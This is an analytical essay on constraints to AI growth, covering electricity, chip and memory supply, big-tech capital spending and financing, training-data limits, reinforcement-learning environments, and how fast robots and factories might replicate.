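A company that started work on a data centre and a new power plant at the end of 2026 could have the data centre by 2028, but might wait until late 2031 to connect the plant to the grid. Some companies therefore build gas plants next to their data centres or buy the output of an existing power station. The two-year figure for gas assumes that turbines are available, so a long wait for them would delay these gas plants too.

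AI companies can afford expensive electricity because their chips cost far more than the plants that power them. In 2024 an H100 cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt it needed, while a gas plant cost $900 per kilowatt, or perhaps $2,500 with carbon capture. Epoch AI calculated that paying for all the necessary power plants and their running costs would add about 20% to a developer's hardware bill, rising to 40% by 2030 as computing became cheaper. Epoch AI and EPRI consider it plausible that AI data centres will have more than 50 gigawatts of power capacity in the United States by 2030 and more than 100 worldwide. The United States has built power plants at this speed before, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010.

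Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that by late 2026 a lack of power for new data centres had made expansion slower and more expensive. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other firms were late in delivering capacity. States and utilities also want protection against projects that never open. Quartz (2026) describes a Virginia rule that makes large customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Moratoria on data centres could add further delays. So far the setbacks have lasted months, and the industry still opened its first gigawatt site in 2026.

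### Chips and memory

TSMC prints AI processors on silicon discs called wafers. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data much faster than ordinary memory. This reduces the time processors spend waiting for data, a problem Dettmers describes.

In 2024, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the supply of AI chips more than wafers did. TSMC expected to package about 34,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and planned to increase that by 60% a year, to about 87,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI forecast that production of AI chips would grow by 30–100% a year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's.

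Memory makers can increase HBM output quickly by converting factories that make ordinary memory, or DRAM. Much of the two- to threefold increase expected in 2024 came from these conversions. But phones, personal computers and servers also need DRAM, and shifting production to HBM contributed to the memory shortage of 2026. Once a maker has converted all the capacity it can spare, further growth depends on new factories.

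One analyst firm expected HBM production to grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, and SK Hynix, then the leading maker, expected demand to grow by 60%. If chips also become 44% faster each year and need no more memory, the computing power that factories ship can grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year, well short of the fourfold annual growth in the computing power used for training runs. Better software could reduce the amount of memory needed. When Google Research released TurboQuant, a way to run models with far less memory, investors sold shares in memory makers, according to Investing News Network. One analyst thought that making models cheaper to run might increase demand for memory in the long run.

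The two million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's wafer capacity for 5-nanometre chips. If production of AI chips doubled every year, it would fill that capacity by 2028, or by 2030 at 60% annual growth. AI firms could then outbid phone makers for TSMC's other advanced production lines. Apple once took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, so one industry can plausibly dominate the best factories.

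After that, chip supply could grow only as fast as TSMC built factories and ASML supplied their chip-printing machines. TSMC's wafer capacity grew by 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it could grow by 27% a year if TSMC raised its investment by 50% a year. Together with faster chips, this would increase the computing power shipped 1.8-fold a year, doubling it every fourteen months. Chip manufacturing is therefore the hardest constraint to relax quickly with money, but AI could still grow faster than most industries ever do.

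### What the four largest spenders can afford

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals their October plans at $720–740 billion. Most of the money goes to AI, though Amazon's figure also covers its other businesses.

The table shows where different growth rates in spending would lead by 2030, assuming world output of about $120 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would require growth of 38%. Growth of 60% would match the top of a Bank of America estimate for 2027. The last column uses Epoch AI's (2025) typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt for a complete data centre.

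| Annual growth after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Share of present world output | Data centres that 2027–2030 spending would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | 100 gigawatts |
| 38% | $2.6 trillion | 2% | 240 gigawatts |
| 60% | $4.8 trillion | 4% | 370 gigawatts |
| 77% | $7.1 trillion | 6% | 510 gigawatts |

If spending kept growing at 77%, four companies would spend about a quarter as much as the whole world now invests. Their new data centres would need more than 477 gigawatts of electricity, the average that the United States generated in 2023. Spending will almost certainly stop growing this fast before 2030.

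But companies don't need to sustain that growth to meet the forecasts for AI. Four years of spending at the 2026 level would pay for 100 gigawatts, about what Epoch AI and EPRI consider plausible for the whole world by 2030. The true figure would be lower, because some of the money goes elsewhere and some has to replace old chips (Alphabet expects its servers to last six years).

The four companies used to pay for AI out of their profits and can no longer do so comfortably. Fitzgerald finds that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value on the day after their results. Alphabet plans to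 raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 is $1,163 billion of spending by the big cloud companies and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. This implies that their businesses would bring in about $1 trillion. If that amount then grew by 20% a year, roughly as fast as big technology companies' profits have grown lately, and spending grew by 60% a year, the shortfall would be about $660 billion in 2028 and $1.5 trillion in 2029. By comparison, AI companies and data-centre projects of every kind issued just over $500 billion of debt in the first eleven months of 2026.

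### The price of borrowing

*The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) describes a growing worry that the world may not have enough capital for everyone's AI plans. Borrowing in general has also become more expensive. In 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term US government bonds reached their highest level since 2002.

A Reuters analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compared the extra interest that investors demand on AI companies' and projects' bonds over safe bonds. Over three months, it rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects, but by 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Lenders see the projects as riskiest because the projects spend heavily at the start and collect rent only much later.

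Lenders are still willing to finance AI, but they want collateral or a rich borrower. The yield on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to about 17.5%. A firm that borrowed the whole $29 billion cost of a gigawatt site at that rate would owe about $5 billion a year in interest. CoreWeave says it plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027. It expects to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan, which is secured by Nvidia chips and covers more than 90% of the related spending.

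The largest companies would also find it hard to cut back quickly. Alphabet has signed contracts for $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. Together these are about five times its planned capital spending for 2026. Such contracts would keep construction going for some time after investors lost confidence.

### What AI companies earn

The spending makes sense only if customers eventually pay for it. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do a tenth of their work might justify trillions of dollars of investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, notes that the revenue of leading AI companies had been tripling every year. At that pace, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to support a $200 billion cluster of chips. Each model would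 cost much less to develop than the cluster it trains on, because the company can use the same chips for many models.

Anthropic's IPO filing provides the best public accounts of an AI company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from twice revenue in the first half of 2025. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

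The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of this was not cash spent. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for Anthropic shares, and the rising value of these notes and similar instruments accounts for $72.4 billion of the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that period, and that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

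Anthropic has committed to buy far more compute than its savings could cover. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 17 times the company's annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic could pay this within a few years if its revenue tripled every year, but not if growth slowed sharply, and Mowshowitz notes that growth did slow in the third quarter. Investors have noticed the risk. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), some valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion a week earlier.

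OpenAI's finances are less certain. The figure of about $70 billion for its annualised revenue is unconfirmed, and it has postponed its listing to 2027 without publishing comparable accounts, so outsiders can't say confidently how fast it is using up cash. This uncertainty extends to the cloud companies, because part of their expected income is money that AI developers have promised to pay them.

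### The cost of longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues that much recent improvement comes from letting models reason for longer before they answer. A company pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If each further improvement takes several times as much reasoning as the last, the best results soon become too expensive for ordinary use.

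In Epoch AI's 2024 study, reasoning step by step improved a model's answers about as much as ten times more training compute would have, but each answer cost ten times as much to produce. Two more improvements of the same kind would make an answer a thousand times as expensive as the original.

Epoch AI's researchers are more optimistic about inference. In the same study, they describe how a company could have a model produce carefully reasoned answers, select the good ones, and train the next model on them. The new model could then give answers of similar quality without the long reasoning. They estimate that producing this material would cost about as much as the training, so the company would double its training cost once instead of paying ten times as much for every answer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* adds that the compute for running models is unlikely to crowd out training, because running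 a model over its lifetime probably takes about as much compute as training it.

Ord's argument also depends on how quickly inference gets cheaper. If better chips and software cut the cost of reasoning tenfold in a year, a company can run its model ten times as long on a problem without charging more. Meta says it expects to make its AI assistant Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but this is the company's own forecast for a product that doesn't yet make money. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. Its compute costs rose fourfold in a year while its revenue rose 14-fold, so inference costs probably haven't been prohibitive so far.

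Ord could still be right about the direction. Companies once used falling costs to lower prices or build larger models, but they may soon need most of the savings to pay for longer reasoning. That expense would also hinder automated research, where AI agents compete with experiments for chips.

### Which constraint comes first

Electricity already limits how soon new sites can open, but companies have so far overcome most of the shortage by paying more. Money seems more likely than electricity to be the first constraint to slow growth substantially, probably in 2028. Unless AI revenue rises fast enough, the largest companies would by then have to borrow more each year than the whole AI industry did in 2026. If investors lose confidence, the slowdown could come in 2027. Limits on chip factories would follow between 2028 and 2030.

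Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs would have to slow around then even without a financial problem. It has been growing four- to fivefold a year, while Epoch AI expects the world's total AI computing capacity to grow about 2.3-fold a year. The largest runs have been able to grow faster than the total because each used only a small share of it, about 2.5% in 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a single company could devote at most about a quarter of world capacity to one run. At present growth rates, the largest run would reach that share between late 2028 and late 2029, or about a year later if companies also let their runs take longer. After that, the computing power of the largest runs could grow only as fast as total capacity.

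A shortage of power, chips or money would delay the largest training runs by one to three years, but it would not stop growth. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in late 2029. If growth slowed to 2.3-fold a year at the start of 2028, it would reach that level in early 2031. At 1.8-fold, the pace that new chip factories might support, it would take until spring 2032. A financial crash could cause a longer delay, though it would not stop the software loop.

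## Whether training data runs short

A model trained with more compute usually also needs more training text. The supply of text could therefore slow AI progress even if companies could buy all the power and chips they wanted.

### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the amount of text people have produced with the amount that AI developers use. They put the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words and expected it to grow by 4–5% a year. They projected that training datasets, which were growing by more than 50% a year, would reach the size of that stock before 2026, and that lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

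Datasets did grow that large. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (roughly 11 trillion words). But a revised version of the paper from the same year, summarised in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there was far more usable text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using it more than once.

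The revision projects demand from two sources with equal weight, the past growth of datasets and the expected growth of compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the most efficient balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. A training run of C operations therefore uses D tokens, where

D = √(20C/6)

Because of the square root, a run with four times the compute needs only twice the text. The table applies the formula to the estimated stock, assuming the largest runs grow fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ operations in mid-2024.

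| Stock of text (tokens) | Largest run it can supply (operations) | When runs reach that size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | mid-2027 |
| 300 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | early 2029 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ | late 2030 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate when developers will have used the full stock of text, giving a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. The date is a year or two earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. The training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens, well above the central estimate of the stock.

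Public text has not run out yet. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human data is therefore wrong about the quantity, and OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* also disputes it. Quality is a more immediate problem than quantity, but Tom Davidson thinks shortages of both are already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs.

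More human text would be hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks could raise the total stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

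AI can also generate text for training. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. However, when models are trained repeatedly on their own output, that output can become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text helps, and training on AI-generated text works best where a computer can check it.

### From reading to practice

AI companies have since relied heavily on such checks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to companies' growing use of compute for this kind of reinforcement learning.

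Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks that can be scored reliably than on text. Companies build training environments for it, simulated settings where a model can act and receive a score. Epoch AI calls the creation of good environments a key bottleneck and cites a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of each task. If a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. A developer that saves a little money on a badly designed task could therefore waste much more on compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this argument.

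The need for human experts still limits the supply of training data. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize's description of an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects one observed weakness. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment builder Trajectory Labs, says his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems and that the number of good ones to hire is limited.

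### Why mathematics and code came first

Mathematics and programming have exact rules. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check in training is just as valid outside training. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* contrasts mathematics and programming with fields that have a large sim-to-real gap, where success in a simulation doesn't carry over to the real world.

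Simulators can supply training data for some robot skills more easily than for others. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in a simulator, which produced years of practice in a few hours, and the physical robot could then walk without further changes. Walking is easy to simulate because the floor stays still. Hammering a nail is harder because small errors in simulating grip and friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer.

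Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes a 2017 experiment on simulated hammering. Rewarding the robot only for complete success didn't work. With rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. Such demonstrations are scarce. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours.

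Better simulation may close part of the gap. The Allen Institute for AI trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 varied settings. A real robot using the model could then do simple jobs such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt tasks that involve cloth, rope or a close fit between parts.

Office work takes place largely on computers, but its results often depend on other people. The best score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. But in these tasks a model only has to turn one set of documents into another, while a lawyer also has to deal with clients, opponents and judges.

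Companies are trying to simulate more of this. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* describes an invented pillow manufacturer, with internal emails and staff disputes, and an invented lawsuit with more than 100 documents. An AI system can practise legal research on such a case, but its score for persuading a judge is only as accurate as the designers' idea of what persuades judges. Automatic scoring is unreliable even in programming. Reed notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

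### When results take months

Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI becomes good at what it can practise. For most valuable work, he says, AI companies have descriptions of the job but no record of how people do it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

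An algorithm that needs a thousandth as much data doesn't help if there is no data. Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because a model can't reliably judge success at work it doesn't understand. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a new product until someone offers it. An isolated AI system might therefore improve its test scores without becoming more capable in the world. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

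Medicine shows how much delay this could cause. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* points out that cancer research requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Suppose the trials were shorter, and finding a treatment took twelve of them, each depending on the result of the last. Each trial would take six months to design and another six months to show a result in patients.

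| What AI changes | Time per round | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 12 | 12 years |
| It designs each trial in a day | 6 months | 12 | 6 years |
| It also learns twice as much from each trial | 6 months | 6 | 3 years |
| It also finds a blood test that predicts the result after a month | 1 month | 6 | 6 months |

Instant design only halves the total time. Learning more from each trial helps further, but the largest gain comes from using the blood test to predict recovery. Researchers would need long trials to confirm that these predictions are accurate. Even then, Goodhart's law applies, because a treatment might improve the test result without helping patients.

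Running trials in parallel would provide more data, but each round would take just as long. Running a thousand six-month trials at a time would give 2,000 results a year. A model that makes 64 attempts at each mathematics problem gets as many results from about 31 problems, although a clinical trial provides much more information than the mark for one attempt.

### Davidson's reply

In his September essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers choose experiments. Once AI can do the research, he expects data to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. AI companies can watch their own systems do AI research, see where they fail and create training tasks to address those failures. Better software also achieves the same ability with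 less data, so datasets don't have to keep growing.

He expects two delays. First, companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and on software that people have written. To train AI that surpasses those experts, AI would have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking longer about each one. Second, AI could no longer rely on the enormous amount that people have written about current methods. If it invented a replacement for the transformer, the next model would have no tutorials or code to learn from.

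Davidson argues that these handicaps would affect each stage about equally. If successive improvements would otherwise take six, five and four months, making each take 50% longer gives nine, seven and a half, and six months, so progress still speeds up. But if the delay grew from 50% to 100% and then 150%, the improvements would take nine, ten and ten months, and progress would no longer speed up.

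The reply also depends on where past progress came from. Davidson finds it quite plausible that better data produced a large part of the measured gains in algorithms. If creating such data becomes more expensive by a constant factor, progress slows but the returns to research, r, stay the same. If half of past progress came from human expertise and that source ran out, r would halve, and Davidson and Houlden's median estimate would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, too low for software progress to accelerate. Davidson accepts the same calculation for methods that work best on larger machines, but counts those as a compute problem.

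He has some evidence that the effect is small. In many areas, data quality has been approaching the level of the best human experts, and he thinks it plausible that progress in those areas has not slowed. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

### How little data learning requires

For work outside AI research, Davidson expects an automated research effort to discover learning methods that need no more data than people do. The human brain proves that such methods are possible. According to Transformer, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed.

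The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a sixteen-year-old has spent roughly 80,000 waking hours seeing and moving. But AI wouldn't have to start from nothing either. Davidson notes that models already learn much more efficiently from examples in their instructions than during training. He also distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game.

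The brain is less helpful as a guide to how little compute learning from scarce data could take. In Forethought's podcast, James Tillman questions the idea of an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's. Such a brain would save computation by using tens of thousands of lifetimes of experience, so it would not help where experience is scarce. People may learn from so little partly because their brains are so large. If so, an AI system that learned from equally few examples might need more compute for each one, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer copies of the system.

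Even an efficient learner needs some examples. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee did this, the first attempt would fail and many small difficulties would add several years to the process. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects many to share it if the resulting AI works only for them. He guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

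Recordings could teach AI what experts already know how to do, but not the results of experiments that nobody has run. Recordings of a thousand oncologists might be enough to train a good artificial oncologist, but finding a better cancer treatment would still require trials.

### Speed and breadth

Data limits the breadth of AI's abilities much more than it limits the speed of AI research. An AI company can create coding problems and run small experiments whenever it has spare chips, but a hospital can collect data only as patients arrive. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research years before it became superhuman at medicine or management. Robots would also lag unless simulation improved a great deal.

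The gap's length depends on whether a learning method developed on easy-to-check tasks works on other tasks. Davidson proposes developing one on mathematics and code, then testing how quickly an AI using it learns unfamiliar accounting software, a complex online game or an old government computer system. He concedes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly. If each new profession still needs its own environments and experts, AI's abilities will broaden about as fast as companies can build those environments and people are willing to help.

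## How fast robots, factories and power plants can be built

AI that could do any job at a computer would still need machines to mine, build and repair things. How soon physical production could speed up too depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Some researchers think that soon after AI can do all cognitive work, the stock of robots and factories could double every year, and eventually every few weeks. Sceptics point to mines and chip factories that take years to build, and to robots that break down.

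### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides an industrial explosion into three stages.

| Stage | Claimed speed | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Physical output rises about tenfold | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Robot factories build more robot factories | Robots double about once a year at first | What factories produce relative to their cost, and what robots cost relative to wages |
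| Very small machines copy themselves | Machines double in days or weeks | How fast small animals reproduce |

In the first stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them how to work better. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Forethought therefore expects AI to double the output of individual workers, then triple it through better management. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could also double the manual workforce. *The Industrial Explosion* expects these gains together to raise output about tenfold within a few years. That looks optimistic, because twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials.

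Forethought estimates the doubling time of the second stage in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its buildings and machines were worth. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would need about two years to pay for a copy of themselves. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night at the pace of a very good worker. It would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap cognitive labour from AI brings it back to about one. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

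For the third stage, Forethought relies on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This is the weakest evidence of the three, because a rat eats ready-made food and produces only more rats, while an industrial machine would have to process raw materials and help to reproduce a whole economy.

### What the doubling times imply

A stock of one million robots needs about 13 doublings to reach ten billion, which is more than one for every person on Earth. Forethought also expects robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on other industries, it expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. The lower half of the table applies this to a stock that takes one year to double the first time.

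| Time per doubling | From one million robots to ten billion |
|---|---|
| One year | 13 years |
| Three months | a little over 3 years |
| Two weeks | about 6 months |
| One year at first, halving over every five doublings | 6.5 years |
| One year at first, halving over every three doublings | 4.6 years |
| One year at first, halving with each doubling | 2 years |

When the doubling time halves over every three doublings, the first three doublings take more than half of the total time. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, reaching ten billion robots would take about 14 years instead of 4.6. Early delays therefore affect the total time more than the speed that tiny machines might eventually reach.

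Claims about how fast machines can replicate are easy to get wrong. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes an older design for solar-powered machines called auxons, which would double every six months and could supposedly spread from a football field to all of North America in ten years. Ten years allows twenty doublings, which would multiply the field's area about a millionfold, only enough to cover Delaware. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years.

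### How fast today's industry could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, bases his estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

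The next table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds costs in part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Also the time to build and install equipment | 1.2 years |
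| Also consumption of almost half the output | 2.2 years |

These results agree with Forethought's estimate of about a year. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even without automated research.

Binder's model suggests that construction time slows growth less than it seems to, although some economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* objected that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. Most factories take one to two years. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. Because materials reach a building site gradually, they sit idle for only about half the construction time on average. If every structure took four years to build, the average wait would be two years. With labour costs included and equipment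 arriving quickly, this would raise the doubling time from about 11 months to 17, which still means growth of about 60% a year.

This is the speed an automated economy would eventually settle at, but reaching it would take time. If AI capable of all cognitive work arrived today, Binder expects total production would take several years to double, because few robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years (about 19% growth a year) and again in another two (about 41% a year). Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

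Slow construction is therefore a better argument against explosive growth in the first few years than against explosive growth altogether. Mines, chip factories and power lines could take longer to build than Binder assumes, particularly if they have to wait for permits. His calculation also gives little evidence about whether full automation will happen. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made this criticism, and Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right to doubt full automation.

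### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until it has collected enough energy to make the panels for its copy. Part 4 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the shortest doubling time this allows. If a power system takes time P to generate the energy used to make it, its growth rate is at most 1/P, so it needs at least 0.69 × P to double. In an all-electric economy with today's solar panels, P is about 1.6 years, so power could double no faster than every 13 months.

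Binder's design reduces P to about ten days, mainly by using much less material. Its panels are plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre and need to last only a year, since an economy that doubles every few weeks would soon outgrow them. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light very well, generate the electricity. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night.

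For a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres, P is 10.4 days, which would allow a doubling every 7 days. This ignores the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels, batteries and cables. The faster the system grows, the less each factory has produced by the time the economy needs another one, so each panel has to repay a larger share of the factory. Binder's estimates for all these factories lead to the equation

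g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The solution is about 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Counting the time for processing materials and building factories makes it 16 days. Across his four designs the range is 9 to 23 days, and with up to twelve days of transport delay at every step, the doubling time is still no more than about a month.

These figures are lower limits, and they depend on several inputs:

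- The design needs a lot of land. The panels could supply the world's present energy use from about 0.3% of all land, but they would cover the rest after about eight more doublings, compared with about twelve in Murphy's calculation. At 16 days each, that would take less than five months. Binder doesn't count the time needed to acquire the land.
- At about 100 terawatts, some five times present energy use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. However, reserves only show how much ore people can extract, not how quickly they can open mines.
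- Refining has to become leaner. Measured by the energy needed to build them, today's aluminium and copper plants are 2.4 and 3.4 times as large relative to their output as the ones Binder assumes. An AI model, Claude, helped him design the system and estimated the size of the plants.
- Materials travel 1,000 kilometres on average in his estimate, at roughly the energy cost of rail freight. Robots do all the work, and parts arrive just when the next factory needs them.
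- Nobody yet makes the two-layer panels on a large scale. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to work for a year.

Even if Binder's design worked, it would remove only the energy bottleneck. When he makes energy free in his model of the present economy, the shortest doubling time falls from about 7 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He suggests that robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy because their supply chains are longer. His design is good evidence that energy need not prevent a doubling every few weeks, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could grow that fast.

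### Robots today

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output was growing. The last column extends these rates to 2031.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Output doubles every | Output in 2031 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 66 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million |
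| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years | 960,000 |

Epoch AI warns that the growth rate for humanoid robots comes from a tiny, unusual base. If their output instead doubled every ten months, as output of four-legged robots does, it would reach only about 2.4 million in 2031. The estimates assume that people run the factories, so very capable AI could speed up production.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock. But it would have to work as well as a person and keep running for all six weeks, which today's humanoids can't reliably do.

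### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand its own chips, power stations, mines and robots if every person died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

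Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the robots mainly lack intelligence, so better AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal themselves. Binder's evidence supports Cotra on dexterity. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks.

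That evidence doesn't address Lee's concern about reliability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out is not worth buying, however intelligent it is. Lee also describes Starship, whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects the move from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years. But low profits may also have held Starship back, and a robot that could relieve the shortage of AI chips would attract far more investment.

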